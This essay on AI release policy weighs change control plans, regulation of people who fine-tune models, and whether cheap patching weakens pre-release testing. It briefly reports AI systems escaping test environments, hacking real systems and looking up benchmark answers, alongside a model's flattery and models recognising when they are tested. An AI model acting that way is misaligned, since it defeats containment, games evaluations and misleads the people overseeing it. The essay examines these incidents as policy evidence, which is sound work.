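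The agency's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It sets out a protocol for making them, including the data it will use, the tests the new version must pass and how it will inform users. It then assesses the benefits and risks of the changes individually, and also together to address cumulative drift.

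Suppose a company sells software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, as long as that version still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of test images and doesn't raise more false alarms than before. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply again.

The AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the provider specified in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

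A plan like this would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model. The brain-scan software does one task, and the manufacturer can measure how well it does it. A chatbot may explain tax law to one person and write code for another, and retraining it can affect both uses. The manufacturer's plan works because it lists the ways the device might get worse, and nobody can list all the ways a chatbot might get worse.

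Plans would better suit narrower parts of the system. A lab could commit to releasing a retrained biology classifier only if it caught at least 99% of a secret set of harmful requests. The lab would also compare the result with that of the last assessed classifier, to prevent a slow decline. A plan could also approve certain emergency measures in advance, such as returning to an assessed version or lowering a classifier's cut-off. These measures may inconvenience users or wrongly block a parent's question about an overdose, but they are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

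The code of practice already requires each Model Report to list foreseeable conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and the company must update the report if one of them occurs. A change control plan would add the conditions under which the argument still holds, and the tests that show it does.

Somebody would also have to approve the plan. The FDA can refuse to approve a device, while the AI Office receives Model Reports and California only requires companies to publish their reports. If a lab approved its own plan, that would differ little from the self-written definitions California already allows. An independent auditor might be enough, at least for classifiers, because it could keep the test set secret and rerun it after every change.

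### Whether to regulate people who modify models

The argument for regulating modifiers is that rules for the original developer achieve little if anyone can undo its work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes two ways a modification can increase risk, by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Either can happen by accident, for instance when a company improves a model for legitimate chemistry and also makes it better at designing poisons. The original developer can't predict every such change, so sometimes only the modifier can test for it.

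Toh and Jain make the stronger argument that an assessment of an open-weight model is of little use for judging its derivatives, because safety training is so easy to remove. They would instead control access and not allow anyone to publish the weights of the most capable models. This would remove most of the problem for those models, but it would also prevent the independent research and local repairs that open weights make possible.

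The main argument against regulating modifiers is that so many of them are harmless. Llama-3.1-8B alone had 3,353 public fine-tunes and adapters in January 2026. If a basic assessment cost $5,000, assessing all of them would cost nearly $17 million, for a model far behind the frontier. A volunteer who spent $50 on teaching it Turkish would pay 100 times as much for the assessment as for the training. Many modifiers would stop publishing their models or publish them anonymously. They may also be unable to assess a model well, since they often know little about how the original developer trained it.

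Such a duty might also hinder responsible modifiers more than malicious ones. Someone who removes refusals in order to misuse a model has little reason to report it. The maintainer of a medical chatbot, who probably would file a report, might have to wait for an assessment before applying a safety repair, leaving users with the faulty version in the meantime. Any rule for modifiers should therefore exempt urgent repairs, or at least let maintainers release them before completing the assessment.

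Williams and colleagues consider three approaches: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to limit the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. Governments should then monitor modifiers and be ready to regulate a small group of them if modifiers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

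That order seems right, mainly because the most dangerous modification that needs little compute is also the easiest to foresee. The Commission justifies putting duties on large-scale modifiers partly by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how they will change the risk. Removing refusals is already common, so this argument doesn't excuse the original provider from considering it. Before publishing the weights of a very capable model, a developer should test a copy with its refusals removed and decide whether it would be willing to release that copy. Williams and colleagues warn that rules on original developers could make them overly restrictive. Some would probably not publish weights at all.

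If governments regulate modifiers, compute is a poor way to choose which ones. A threshold of one third covers a company that spends millions teaching a model more languages, but not someone who spends $200 removing its refusals. A better rule might apply to anyone who publishes a version of a highly capable model after deliberately removing its safeguards against weapons or cyberattacks. This rule would exempt nearly all Llama derivatives, and a site such as Hugging Face could help enforce it by testing suspicious uploads. It wouldn't cover people who share files privately, and regulators would still have to decide how capable a model must be before the rule applies.

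## Does cheap patching weaken safety work before release

The rules on reassessment mostly let a lab decide when a model is ready for the public, and a lab that can patch cheaply may release it too early. The argument has three premises: patching a fault costs the lab less than finding it before release, releasing early earns money, and the lab bears only part of the harm the fault does before the patch. If all three are true, a lab that counts only its own costs will release models sooner, and with more faults, than is good for everyone else.

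### A fault that the lab would rather fix later

Suppose a lab is about to release a model that states the wrong dose for a fever medicine. Using invented numbers, say that finding and correcting the fault before release costs 3 units of money, and patching it after release costs 1. Until the patch arrives, the fault causes 4 units of harm, of which the lab bears 1 through refunds and lost customers.

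| | Cost to the lab | Cost to society, including the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Fix before release | 3 | 3 |
| Release, then patch | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 |

The lab saves 1 by waiting until after release to fix the fault, and society loses 2.

The lab leaves the fault until after release only because the patch is cheap. If the patch cost 2.5, fixing the fault later would cost the lab 3.5 in total, so the lab would fix it before release, at a cost to society of 3. Cutting the price of the patch from 2.5 to 1 therefore leaves society worse off by 2.

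For a minor fault, the same price cut helps. If the harm were only 1 and the lab bore a quarter of it, the lab would patch later at either price, and the cheaper patch would lower society's cost from 3.5 to 2. More generally, let D be the amount a lab saves by patching instead of fixing the fault earlier, H the harm before the patch, and s the lab's share of that harm. The lab makes the wrong choice for society when

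D < H < D / s

Here D is 3 − 1 = 2 and s is a quarter, so the lab chooses badly when the harm from a fault is between 2 and 8. Below 2, patching later is cheaper overall, and above 8, the lab's own share of the harm is large enough to make it fix the fault before release. But the lab may still leave the worst faults until after release, because a company can't pay for more harm than it is worth, so its share shrinks as the harm grows. If the lab bears only 1% of the harm, the upper limit rises from 8 to 200.

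Copies that never receive the patch add to the problem. Suppose the weights are public, half of the copies stay unpatched, and people keep using those for five times as long as the patch took to arrive. All the copies together did harm worth 4 before the patch, so the unpatched half does 2 more in each further period of that length, or 10 in total. This raises society's cost from 5 to 15. If the lab still bore a quarter of the harm, its own cost would be 4.5, and it would fix the fault before release. But victims may have no way to trace a compressed copy of a merged model back to the lab. If they can't, the lab's cost stays at 2, and it releases the model with the fault.

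### What economists concluded about software

Ordinary software has the same trade-off. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that decides when to release a buggy product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Their model depends on the fixed cost of a patch. A patch that costs $1 million to develop and almost nothing to copy costs about $100 per customer with 10,000 customers and about $1 with a million. A carmaker has to pay for every repair in a recall, so selling more cars doesn't make each repair much cheaper. A software firm therefore has a reason to release early, with more bugs, and patch them once the market is larger. In the model, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, and invests more in fixing it after release.

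However, a less quoted result is that the software monopolist still releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is compatible with the more quoted result, which compares the firm with a maker of physical goods rather than with the social ideal.

A likely reason is that the firm can't charge customers for everything they gain from getting the product early. Suppose an extra month of use is worth 10 to customers, bugs in that month cost them 4, and extra patching costs the firm 4. Society would gain 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 from the earlier release. But if the firm can charge only half of the customers' net gain of 6, it earns 3 and spends 4, so it waits. An AI lab could make the same mistake by holding back a model whose benefit to doctors would have outweighed the harm from its faults.

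Most AI labs don't have a monopoly, though. A working-paper version, *Sell First Fix Later* (2003), also covers two competing firms. The one whose product is worth more to customers always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and receive better support later. The monopolist waits longer than is best for society, so releasing somewhat earlier could be an improvement, and the result doesn't prove that competing firms release too early.

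Hosted software is a closer match for a model like ChatGPT. *Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) compares a vendor that runs the software for its customers with one whose customers run it themselves. In the paper's model, the hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet its best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to fix a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit, despite its higher costs from defects.

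This result casts some doubt on the hope that labs will test more if they bear more of the harm. *Patching the Cloud* compares two ways of supplying software, not two liability laws, so it doesn't show that lawsuits would make labs release sooner. Even with hosted software, patching may leave fewer defects than would be best for society.

### Harm to people who never bought the product

These models are mathematical, so their results depend on their assumptions. For AI, the most important assumption is who the faults harm. Buyers will pay less for a product whose faults harm them, so the vendor will lose some revenue, but they have no reason to pay less if the faults harm other people.

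In the example of the early release, suppose the bugs cost 8 instead of 4. If buyers bear this cost, their net gain from the extra month falls to 2. The firm can charge them only 1, which doesn't cover the 4 it would spend on patching, so it waits. Waiting is the right decision because early release would cost society 2. If strangers bear the 8 instead, buyers still gain 10 from the extra month. The firm then charges them 5, spends 4 on patching and releases early, even though society still loses 2.

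AI models can harm both their users and other people. Wrong advice about a dose of fever medicine hurts the family that asked for it. A jailbreak that helps someone attack a hospital's computers gives that user what they wanted but hurts patients who may never have used the model. METR, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, similarly notes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release is standard for cars, toys and medical devices, where the main risk is to the consumer, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the wider public. So the finding that a monopolist is too cautious probably doesn't apply to the cyberattacks and biological weapons that labs test for.

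The drawbacks of a patch are also harder to estimate for AI, because the estimate should include the retesting and the harmless requests that a stricter classifier blocks. These make patching less attractive than the lab's first estimate might suggest.

Looking for faults before release is getting more expensive too. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that the testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, who runs the company, said that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy it. For many faults, patching is therefore probably still cheaper than searching, though by less than it first appears.

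Arora and colleagues also assume that a vendor can repair extra copies at almost no cost. This is realistic for a hosted model but not for open weights. Another theoretical paper, *The effect of liability and patch release on software security*, finds that patches can improve security and benefit society if they are cheap for customers to install or for the vendor to develop. Users of a hosted chatbot pay nothing to install a correction, but the owner of a fine-tuned copy may have to pay for a new training run.

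### How much a fault can cost the lab

A lab's own losses may be much more than a quarter of the harm, or even exceed the total harm. Anthropic lost nineteen days of sales of Fable 5 in June 2026 because of a bypass that it considered minor. Suppose the lab in the first example expects a 50% chance of a suspension that would cost it 3. Releasing the model with the fault would then cost it 1 + 1 + 1.5 = 3.5 on average, so it would rather pay 3 to fix the fault before release.

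Losing customers should also make labs careful, but only about faults that customers notice, and complaints about needless refusals push labs towards weaker safeguards.

Lawsuits could compensate outsiders for some of the harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with this and with Amodei's view that liability alone isn't enough, because the incentives are misaligned. A victim has to connect the harm to a particular model, which is difficult if the attacker hides which one they used. No company could adequately compensate the victims of a pandemic.

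The calculation also includes what the lab loses by waiting. Explaining why Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when leading US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that caution is profitable, because the announcement also covered other matters and one morning's trading can't show how many customers Anthropic will lose if a competitor releases a better model first. It does suggest that a lab with a reputation for safety can sometimes delay a release without an immediate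 financial penalty.

### What a lab can learn only by releasing a model

The first example also assumed that spending 3 before release would definitely reveal the fault. Suppose instead that the lab spends 3 on a search that finds and fixes the fault with probability q. If the search fails, the lab releases the model and society pays the usual 5 for harm and a patch. Searching is worthwhile for society only if

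3 + (1 − q) × 5 < 5

which means that q has to be above 60%. For a fault that nobody has thought to test for, the chance may be close to zero. More of the tests that OpenAI ran on GPT-4o in April 2025 would hardly have helped, because none of them measured flattery. Users noticed it within days.

That is a good reason to expect some faults after release and prepare for them, but a poor reason to skip tests that would probably work. Public use also reveals some faults much better than others. People complain about a chatbot that praises bad ideas, but an attacker who finds a useful jailbreak is unlikely to report it.

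A broader argument for early release is that society needs time to adapt to new abilities. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on a blog linked to the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, applies this argument to a high-stakes case in which a lab can use a new model to develop an even more capable one long before the public sees either. If the first model has harmful goals, it might pass them on to its successor, and a test just before public release would come too late. Delaying only the public release also widens the gap between what the lab's staff can use and what everyone else knows about. The essay warns that this concentrates power, leaves governments less prepared and keeps better tools from people who work on safety or defend computer systems.

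The essay therefore recommends delaying public release only if the lab also slows development and its own use of the model. It applies this to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had been using internally since February 24, 2026, and which was still unavailable to the public four months later. The essay tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, since the risk of a global catastrophe was low. It raises a similar worry that liability might make a lab delay public release without changing its internal use.

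The essay acknowledges that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and that the effect over one to five years is unclear. It says that perhaps the biggest drawback of releasing is faster AI research by competitors, because a rival lab could use the public model to do research or train its own model on the public model's answers.

This is a serious argument about when the public should get access to new abilities, but it does little to justify releasing models with faults that labs could have fixed. A lab can release models often, in small steps, and still test each one properly. The argument is also stronger for abilities that help defenders about as much as attackers. The essay itself suggests that defenders are at a greater disadvantage in biology than in cybersecurity, and that refusals hinder them less in biology.

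### Dangers that arise before release

Neither a patch after release nor a test just before it can prevent harm that happens earlier. METR describes three such dangers: a thief might steal the weights, an employee might misuse the model, or the model might pursue goals its developers didn't intend while it is still in training or internal use.

Theft is particularly hard to undo, and switching off a public service doesn't remove the risk, because the weights remain valuable to a thief for as long as the lab stores them. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants labs to test earlier, at least before many employees use a model, and to secure the weights before training an even more powerful one. It calls on labs to monitor internal use and be more open about dangerous abilities.

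By 2026, these were practical concerns. Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their safety. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, responded that public release was "no longer the important barrier for harm". *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and, in some cases, hacked into real systems.

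More testing therefore adds risk. In the first example, the cost of 3 for finding a fault before release should account for the chance that the model does damage during the search. If a model can break into other companies' systems, the lab needs strong containment before it starts looking for the fault. A cheap patch after launch doesn't remove that need, and a lab that plans its safety work around the launch date may start that work too late.

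### What labs have done before releases

Some of Anthropic's decisions in 2026 fit the argument that easy patches replace safety work done before release. At the launch of Fable 5, the company relied on a system prompt edit instead of retraining how the model handles self-harm. It also relied on hidden limits on AI research, partly because visible ones would have taken longer to build.

A better use of easy patching is to start with very strict safeguards and loosen them after release, as Anthropic did with biology on Fable 5. Doctors and students had a weaker model until Anthropic narrowed its near-total block, but would-be attackers didn't get a period of open access before a patch. This approach doesn't work for a fault such as flattery, which has no obvious group of questions to block.

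Anthropic's latest decision fits the argument less well. In late November, Amodei disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. According to the statement quoted by Johnson, Anthropic had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. The pause delayed some launches. It is separate from the six-week delay in training, although some news coverage combined the two.

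A classifier is one of the easiest parts of a hosted system to patch after release. Anthropic could have launched the models and retrained the classifiers later, as it had done with Fable 5 in July, but it chose to wait, so easy patching doesn't always lead a lab to release first. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring, which partly addresses METR's concern about internal use.

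Amodei says Anthropic can persuade competitors to adopt safer practices by showing that they are possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He has an obvious interest in presenting the company this way. But according to Nolan, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Those transfers take staff away from other work, so they are better evidence of effort than a promise would be.

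Anthropic was also under pressure. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and several prominent safety researchers had broken with it in recent months. It may have judged that another public failure would hurt it more than a delay would. That would still count against the simple version of the incentive argument, because it would mean Anthropic expected to bear a large share of the consequences.

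Even a costly delay to a training run may do little to slow the arrival of dangerous models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that six weeks without the planned training run would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. He thinks this somewhat understates the delay. The estimate also leaves out any benefit from extra security work Anthropic might do in those six weeks, which could matter more than the days gained.

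OpenAI's promise to let behaviour problems block a launch came only after the GPT-4o rollback. This suggests that a public embarrassment can lead a lab to do more safety work before its next release, though OpenAI hasn't shown how many launches the rule has stopped.

Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before release. Several groups may have to share one connection with a limit on the number of requests, so they can't run large tests in time. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says part of the problem is that access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they evaluate.

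The incentive argument predicts shorter testing, but cheap patching isn't the only possible cause. Labs are racing each other, computing power is expensive, and most testers have no legal right to access the models. Any of these could shorten the tests even if patches were very expensive. The reports also concern outside testers, and a lab might give them less time while doing more tests itself. Anthropic has since given evaluators from METR and two other organisations access similar to that of its employees, which may ease the lack of time for outside testers at that company.

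### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

If easy patching makes labs less careful, labs that can't recall their models should take more care before release. One example is the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training. The company put the model in its own apps and API on October 23, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by November 4. Until it published them, it could still correct the model for everyone.

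Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at hacking as post-training increased, although nobody had set out to teach it this. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

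The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. Each had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. Each received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and succeeded if it made the program run arbitrary code within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other open models.

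| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The company accepted some loss of ability, but the model it released was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

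The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks with stronger defences than those in its earlier tests. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on these networks. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network.

Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. That comparison leaves out who can use the models' abilities. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to approved customers and blocked offensive hacking on Fable 5. K3.1 Pro therefore probably gave some attackers abilities they couldn't get from Anthropic, even if it was no more capable than existing models. Moonshot also pointed out that open weights help organisations inspect old software that rarely gets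 a security review. This benefit is real, and it probably comes from the same skills that made the model dangerous.

The case gives limited support to the idea that labs do more safety work before a release they can't take back. Moonshot removed data, measured the effect and published the result, which is more than many developers do. But it had other reasons to act. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week earlier, and K3 had attracted attention in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. Outsiders don't know what Moonshot would have done for a hosted model, so they can't tell how much of its effort came from being unable to patch released copies.

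### How to measure the effect of patch costs

Arora and colleagues, and Choudhary and Zhang, modeled what a firm should do under certain assumptions rather than measuring what real firms did. The evidence from AI labs consists of individual decisions, each with several possible causes, and doesn't show whether cheaper patches lead a lab to do less safety work before release.

A useful study would need records from many releases. For each release, a lab could report the staff time and computing power it spent on safety tests, the number of days between finishing the model and launching it, and what each later patch cost. The most valuable record would be a list of the faults the lab knew about at launch and what it did about each one. It would separate faults that the tests missed from faults that the lab decided to leave for later. The incentive argument is mainly about the second kind, but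 counts of faults found after release include both. Those counts also rise when more people use a model, even if it is no worse than the last one.

Researchers could then look for a change that suddenly made patching easier. Suppose a lab develops a tool that cuts the time to retrain a classifier from three weeks to three days. If the argument is right, the lab should start launching models with more known faults, or spend less time testing them, compared with a similar lab without the tool. Without such a change, comparing labs would be misleading, because a well-run lab may be good at both testing and patching.

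Another comparison could use a company that releases both hosted and open-weight models of similar ability. If the ability to patch affects how much the company tests, we would expect it to test the open-weight models more thoroughly. Close enough pairs are hard to find because companies often keep their most capable models hosted. Labs probably already have much of this information in their internal launch reviews, and the EU's AI Office could ask for the lists of known faults along with the Model Reports it receives.
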